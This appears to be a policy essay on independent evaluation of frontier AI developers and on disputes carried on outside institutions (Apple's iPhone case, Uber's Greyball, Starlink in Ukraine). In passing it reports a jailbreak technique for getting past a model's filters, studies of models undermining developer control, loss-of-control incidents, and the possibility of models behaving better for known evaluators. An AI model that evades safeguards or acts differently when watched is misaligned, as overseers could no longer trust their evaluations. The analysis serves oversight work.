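State laws rely more on company disclosure than on outside inspection. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they use outside assessors, and to disclose how far outsiders were involved in assessing each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of how they assessed the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months. The law requires no outside audit, so the state would mostly rely on the threat of a fine for false or misleading statements. The fine can be up to $1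 million, which is small for a company of Anthropic's size.

Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, while the federal review is not mandatory. But the leading developers release several models a year, so an auditor might examine some of them only after millions of people have used them. The audit's value will also depend on whether the auditor tests the models or only checks that the company followed its own framework. A company with a weak framework could easily pass the second kind of audit.

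### What evaluators inside the companies have seen

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

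Anthropic had softened its position by 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. The architecture could matter for safety, since an outsider who does not know it may not know whether the model does some of its reasoning in a form people cannot read.

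OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

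| Evaluation | What evaluators see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR on four developers' internal agents, February–March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw reasoning | Their own conclusions; companies approve any non-public evidence |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The final model, a version without guardrails, raw reasoning | A post that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve |
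| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring, July–August | Internal code, documents and some staff, always accompanied | A broad summary, without saying what OpenAI had redacted |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Most internal systems | Their own findings, with redactions they can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; staff remarks only if OpenAI attests to them or Apollo confirms them independently |
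| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected safety tests | Results for released models only |

Evaluators have used the freedom they had. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 and judged the company's redactions against four criteria. In May, METR (2026) published its view that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, METR criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. A company with a veto might well have blocked that criticism.

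The restriction on Transluce is the most serious one in the table, because outsiders have no other way to test models that stay inside a company. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a release, but it will not give them to a regulator. It will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know about some of the gaps.

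Evaluators may also struggle to hear from employees. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

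thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That is a serious omission, since an evaluator with access to internal records could check those commitments more easily than it could prove that a model is safe.

### Settling a dispute about a jailbreak

In June 2026, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous Amazon's technique for getting past Fable's filters was. Much of the disagreement was about facts that a neutral evaluator could have checked with tests.

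It would have needed Amazon's exact prompts and results, the public version of Fable, and Mythos. It would also have needed other companies' models for comparison, and a set of unpublished hacking tasks that no model had seen in training. Suppose that it had 100 such tasks and got these results, which are invented:

| Model and method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Fable, ordinary requests | 5 |
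| Fable, Amazon's technique | 40 |
| Mythos | 70 |
| Best model that anyone can download | 35 |

With these results, Anthropic would be wrong to call the gap narrow, because the technique would unlock more than half of what Mythos can do. But the government would have little evidence that Fable gave attackers anything new. Fable's lead of five tasks over the downloadable model could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about seven tasks. If the downloadable model had completed only five tasks, the government's case would be much stronger.

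The evaluator could also have searched Anthropic's logs for other people using the technique. It would have needed the government's evidence and staff with security clearances to check the reported claim that a China-linked group had got into Mythos.

All this might take about a week, since British and American testers published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after its launch. But the evaluator would need to have 100 good hacking tasks, access and clearances ready before a dispute began, because nobody could arrange them all in a week. Its contract would also have to let it report to both sides without the developer's approval, which METR could not do with GPT-5.6 Sol.

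It is less clear who could do this. CAISI has the technical experience, but it belongs to the department that sent the order. In November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked staff at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to one of its own offices (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). METR depends on Anthropic for access. A joint team from CAISI and Britain's AISI would have been more credible than either alone, though the US government would have had to accept a foreign government's involvement.

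Even with perfect test results, officials would have to choose between the two standards Hoefer described. In the invented example, they would leave Fable on sale if they considered only what it added for attackers, but withdraw it if they considered only its abilities. No test can show how much risk is worth accepting so that defenders can use the same tool. Someone would also have to decide what to do with the model during the week of testing. Officials could have asked Anthropic to block all security-related requests for those few days, which would have disrupted its customers much less than a complete shutdown.

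### Money, theft and missing powers

Developers choose their evaluators, and some also pay them. Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess. That is sensible, but a consultant who hopes for more business from the company has much the same reason to be lenient.

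Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and office space. This removes one conflict of interest, but OpenAI still approves the staff and could decline to renew the arrangement. A regulator could assign assessors at random, as Anthropic has proposed, and pay them from a fee on all developers, so no company could punish a critical assessor by hiring another.

A company can also discourage its staff from talking to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of them claimed that staff were now afraid to speak to outsiders, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an employee who has watched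 colleagues lose their jobs may hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. Private interviews and legal protection for staff would help more than another promise of access.

The companies' fear of theft is reasonable, since each additional person with access adds a way for weights or trade secrets to leak. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the evaluators used the company's devices, which never left the building. Companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. That would protect secrets, but few people have the skills for this work, and an evaluator who sees several companies can better judge which of them is careless. For some tests, protected hardware could reduce the conflict between protecting secrets and evaluating models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with the nonprofit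 OpenMined in March on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential.

Governments may not have enough experts to use better access to models. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, gave up Anthropic shares to become CAISI's director, but the administration pushed him out after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. Almost anyone who knows how frontier developers work has worked for one or hopes to, so a government that rejects such people will have to rely on the companies' explanations.

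The last objection is that evaluators can find a danger but have no power to act on it. METR could publish its criticism of Anthropic's risk report, but it could not make the company change its conclusion or stop using the model. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws METR and Redwood Research reported in its production safeguards, but the two evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Publishing findings can still help people who have the power to act. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, citing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Reliable evaluations would give a court in such a case better evidence than the company's account. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. To prevent harm, a law would have to specify which findings an evaluator must report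 to a regulator and how quickly the developer must respond. It would also have to let the regulator restrict the model if the response was inadequate, and let the developer appeal.

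## When power is used outside institutions

A law that lets regulators stop a model and lets developers appeal works only if both sides use it. In 2026 the US government pressed AI developers through an unpublished letter and informal requests, and Anthropic fought one penalty in court but negotiated its way out of another. Five conditions might explain when a company or a government goes outside institutions:

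1. No legal channel fits the dispute.
2. One side wants a decision faster than the law can give it.
3. The two sides cannot both check the key facts.
4. One side can get more by acting outside the law's procedures than it expects from a lawful outcome.
5. That side is unlikely to face punishment later, or can easily afford it.

These hypotheses overlap. Suppose a company could earn 1 unit a month in a city that requires a permit (the figures are invented). If a permit takes five months and the city grants 80% of applications, applying is worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 over the first year. Starting without a permit is worth 12, so it is more profitable unless the expected penalty exceeds 6.4. If the city catches only one offender in four, the penalty has to exceed 25.6, which is more than two years' earnings. Slow procedures make applying worth less, and punishment is less likely when officials cannot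 check the facts.

Three disputes over other technologies offer a test.

### Apple and the locked iPhone

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone one of them had used, but the phone was set to erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. On 16 February 2016, prosecutors asked a federal court to make Apple help, and Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym issued the order the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work.

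Apple publicly refused to comply, but it also asked the court to cancel the order, which Pym had made without hearing from the company. In its motion, Apple argued that Congress had considered giving the government this power and decided not to, and that the burden on the company would be unprecedented. Refusing at this stage was lawful. If Apple had lost its appeals and still refused, the court could have punished it for contempt.

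The court never ruled on the arguments. On 21 March, prosecutors told it that an outside company had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later the FBI had the data, and the court withdrew its order at the government's request, 41 days after issuing it. A judge in New York had rejected a similar request in a drug case, and the government appealed, The Daily Dot reported. The government later dropped that request too, after someone supplied the passcode.

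The writer Julian Sanchez recounts that prosecutors had told the court that only Apple could provide the help they needed. That was wrong, but Apple had no way to check. The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) found that, before prosecutors went to court, the head of one FBI unit knew of a supplier that had almost 90% of a solution finished. The unit working on the phone had not made sure that anyone asked him. The inspector general concluded that the FBI's leaders believed what they told Congress and the court.

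The case stayed in court even though the two sides could not both check a central fact. Apple had a respectable legal argument and would have gained little from open defiance. The FBI found a tool that served it better than waiting for a ruling, but it could use that tool under the warrant it already had.

### Uber and the inspectors

Uber began offering rides in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without the permits the city required. City inspectors tried to catch its drivers by ordering rides through the app, and Uber used a program called Greyball to stop the inspectors. According to Fortune (2017), Greyball could cancel requests made near enforcement offices or from accounts whose credit cards seemed to belong to government workers, and could show those users no available cars.

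The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had used Greyball to tag 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to officials, and had denied inspectors 29 rides between 5 and 19 December. Uber's general counsel had approved this, but no public authority had. One inspector swore in a court filing that drivers had cancelled four times in one evening, but the city did not learn why until the New York Times exposed Greyball in March 2017.

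Uber was operating openly, so the city could act without the inspectors' evidence. The city sued within days, and Uber agreed to stop on 21 December. In April 2015 the company got a permit under a trial scheme that explicitly banned it from blocking officials, and permanent rules followed in December. Uber had gained about two weeks of business by evading the inspectors, while the lawful route took about four months.

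Portland closed its investigation into Uber's use of Greyball in September 2017 without a penalty, according to Engadget's *Portland finds Uber used 'Greyball' to evade 16 authorities* (2017). But that same month, London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence, partly because of how the company had explained Greyball. Uber kept operating while it appealed, and it won a shorter licence in 2018.

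Portland also struggled to establish whether the evasion had ended. It compared inspections of cars ordered through the app with surprise inspections at the airport, where officers could walk up to a driver. If Uber had been sending its best drivers to inspectors, the airport results should have been worse, but they were not. The bureau admitted that this could not prove the software was gone. A separate audit by the City of Portland found that transport officials trusted the data companies gave them and still had no assurance against company-wide evasion.

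### Starlink over Ukraine

In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops were trying to retake territory around Kherson when their Starlink terminals, which connect to SpaceX's satellites, stopped working. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Elon Musk had told an engineer to cut coverage there and in some other areas Russia had seized (*Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*, Mint). Staff switched off at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones went dark, artillery crews struggled to aim, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed, though Ukraine later retook the town. The three people believed Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it.

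No government is known to have ordered the cut. Musk controlled a private network, and no regulator had told SpaceX to keep serving a battlefield, so he was not disobeying anyone. But he made a decision about a war that a government would normally make and answer for.

Institutions responded slowly. The Pentagon signed a roughly one-year, $23 million contract for Starlink service in Ukraine in June 2023 (The Japan Times, 2024). That September, after a biography of Musk drew attention to his refusal to provide coverage for an attack on Russian ships in Crimea, the Senate Armed Services Committee began looking into the refusal (Dennis and Tiron, 2023, *Elon Musk’s Starlink service denial in Ukraine war operation prompts Senate scrutiny*). The secretary of the Air Force wondered whether future contracts should say explicitly that the military could use a service in war (Associated Press, *Elon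 Musk’s refusal to provide Starlink support for Ukraine attack in Crimea*). Worries about Musk's control also contributed to the creation of Starshield, a military version of Starlink.

A second episode occurred despite Starshield. On 14 October 2026, speed caps took effect on the service in Ukraine, according to Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon watchdog rejects bipartisan plea to investigate Starlink disruption, AP reports*. The caps disconnected drones that flew too fast, which hampered Ukraine's defence against Russian attack drones. Officials said the caps were lifted on 24 October, according to Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk’s claim that its military violated Starlink’s terms* (2026).

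Nobody has established publicly who limited Starshield in Ukraine. Musk admitted slowing Starlink, the civilian service, and accused Ukraine of breaking its terms of use, but he said the US government controlled Starshield. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk ordered the Starshield slowdown after discussing it with President Trump, according to Geo News' *Musk's Starlink slowdown hampered Ukraine's drone operations, WSJ reports* (2026). Reuters' sources said the order came from inside the White House, according to Playtech's *Elon Musk spune că Pentagonul, nu SpaceX, a limitat Starshield în Ucraina*, but Trump denied giving it.

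Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine. The inspector general's office replied that the department was better placed to answer (Associated Press, *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine*, 2026). Cohen, Hansler and Atwood (2026) reported in *Trump intel chief warned no funding for Musk’s SpaceX without answers* that in November a senior Democrat warned that Congress would withhold money for SpaceX's government systems until it learned who was responsible.

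### The cases side by side

The table scores each dispute from the position of the company or government in the first column. Anthropic appears twice because it disputed the June export order but obeyed it, whereas it sued over the Pentagon's designation.

| Actor and dispute | No fitting channel | Wanted speed | Facts hard to check | More to gain outside | Punishment unlikely or cheap | Result |
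|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, iPhone order | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Fought in court; order withdrawn |
| Uber, Portland | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Evaded inspectors; stopped when sued |
| SpaceX, Kherson | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cut service; no penalty known |
| Unknown, Starshield | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | So far | Service restored after ten days |
| Commerce, June order | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Models offline for 18 days |
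| Anthropic, June order | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Obeyed and negotiated |
| Pentagon, designation | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Still in court |
| Anthropic, designation | No | No | No | No | No | Sued |
| US officials, GPT-5.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | OpenAI limited its release |

If Starshield is left out, the last two conditions fit the cases best. Uber, SpaceX, Commerce, the Pentagon and the officials who approached OpenAI all had more to gain by going outside ordinary procedures and little to fear afterwards, although a district court ruled against the Pentagon. Neither condition applied to Apple or Anthropic, and both stayed within the law.

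Urgency alone does not push a dispute outside institutions. Anthropic was losing customers every day in June and could not test the government's evidence, but it still obeyed. It would have gained very little by defying the Commerce Department.

The Pentagon's designation counts against two of the hypotheses. The department could legally have just stopped buying from Anthropic, but it went further, and the two sides disagreed more about contract terms than about facts. Starshield also fits poorly with the idea that people go outside institutions because no channel exists, since the United States had set up a military service by then and somebody still slowed it.

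Having a better alternative leads a party outside the law only when that alternative is itself a way around the rules, such as hiding from inspectors or making a threat in private. The FBI acted lawfully when it dropped its case against Apple after finding another way into the phone, and so did Meta when it blocked news in Canada rather than pay publishers.

Uber's conduct shows that a firm acting outside institutions can return to them. All five conditions held at least partly when it entered Portland, but it stopped operating there within about two weeks of the first blocked ride. It stopped because the city's lawsuit meant a judge could order it to, and ignoring a judge would have been much riskier than ignoring an inspector. A regulator that can get a court order quickly may therefore not need very large fines.

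### How far the comparison goes

Nine rows are far too few to test five conditions, which have 32 possible combinations even if every answer is a plain yes or no. Several rows also describe two sides of the same dispute, and the disputes are well known because something dramatic happened in them. A different selection could easily give a different pattern.

A worse problem with the scores is hindsight. Uber could not have been sure in 2014 that its punishment would be light, though this is easy to say now that Portland has declined to punish it. It is also close to a truism that people go outside the law when they benefit from it and can get away with it. A fairer test would score a dispute before it ends, and the European Commission's inquiries into AI developers are a good candidate. If a developer that wanted to keep its European business openly defied a Commission order, the hypotheses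 would look much weaker.

Motives are also hard to judge. Singh and Reuel concede that it is unclear whether AI companies undermine state power on purpose or as a side effect. Musk's reported motive in 2022, fear of a nuclear war, had nothing to do with avoiding regulation.

The table includes no silent concessions. If an official drops a clause after a phone call, or a developer delays a model because of what happened to a competitor, there may be no document and no complaint. The public learned about Greyball more than two years after Uber used it in Portland, and about the Kherson order nearly three years after it was given. Successful pressure is probably more common than the table shows, but nobody can say by how much.

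None of the companies had a capability that its own government could not match or control. Starlink came closest, since Ukraine had no adequate substitute, but SpaceX is an American company that depends on American contracts and licences. Segal thinks AI companies could similarly cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules. The cases offer very little evidence about a developer with the decisive lead that Cotra fears, because such a developer might not have to worry about punishment from any state.

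### Signs of a dispute leaving institutions

An unpublished order is an early but inconclusive sign that power is being used outside institutions. Pym also issued her order without first hearing from Apple, but she put it in writing, named the statute and let the company respond. Commerce's June letter cited its legal provisions but did not give Anthropic the details of the security concern. Officials sometimes have to keep evidence secret, but if they also withhold the legal basis or the conditions for lifting an order, the recipient cannot know what to challenge or how to comply.

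Access that depends on personal negotiation is more worrying. A general at US Space Command told senators that Ukraine's access to satellite service was connected to the military's relationships with companies like SpaceX, according to GovExec (2024). In October 2026, Musk reportedly lifted the Starshield caps because Trump ordered him to. Users who get a service back this way have no rule to point to if they lose it again. In AI, outsiders can watch for models that return to the market after a call between a chief executive and a cabinet secretary, without a published test that other developers could also pass.

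Conflicting accounts of who made a decision are another sign that power is being used outside institutions, because a court needs to know whose decision it is reviewing. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), Silicon Valley's members of Congress wrote that either a contractor had made life-and-death decisions by itself or the president had restricted an ally's communications. Those possibilities call for different remedies. It is also a bad sign when the official watchdog refers the question back to the department it is supposed to oversee.

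The same letter threatened closer scrutiny of federal money for Musk's businesses, including more than $700 million for rural broadband. Congress has every right to decide what it pays for, and good reason to hesitate if a supplier is unreliable. But threatening one part of a company's business over its conduct in another can become the kind of pressure the Pentagon put on Anthropic. That risk depends largely on whether Congress holds hearings and passes a law, or the threat alone produces a private deal.

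Greyball suggests that AI regulators could also look for models that behave better for known evaluators than for other customers. To notice the difference, regulators would need accounts and payment cards that the developer could not link to them.

The clearest sign would be a government or company ignoring a court ruling that binds it. None of the disputes in the table has reached that point. Defiance might begin less openly. For example, officials might lose a case over one order and impose the same restriction the next day under another statute, or a developer might remove a model that a court had banned and sell it again under a new name.
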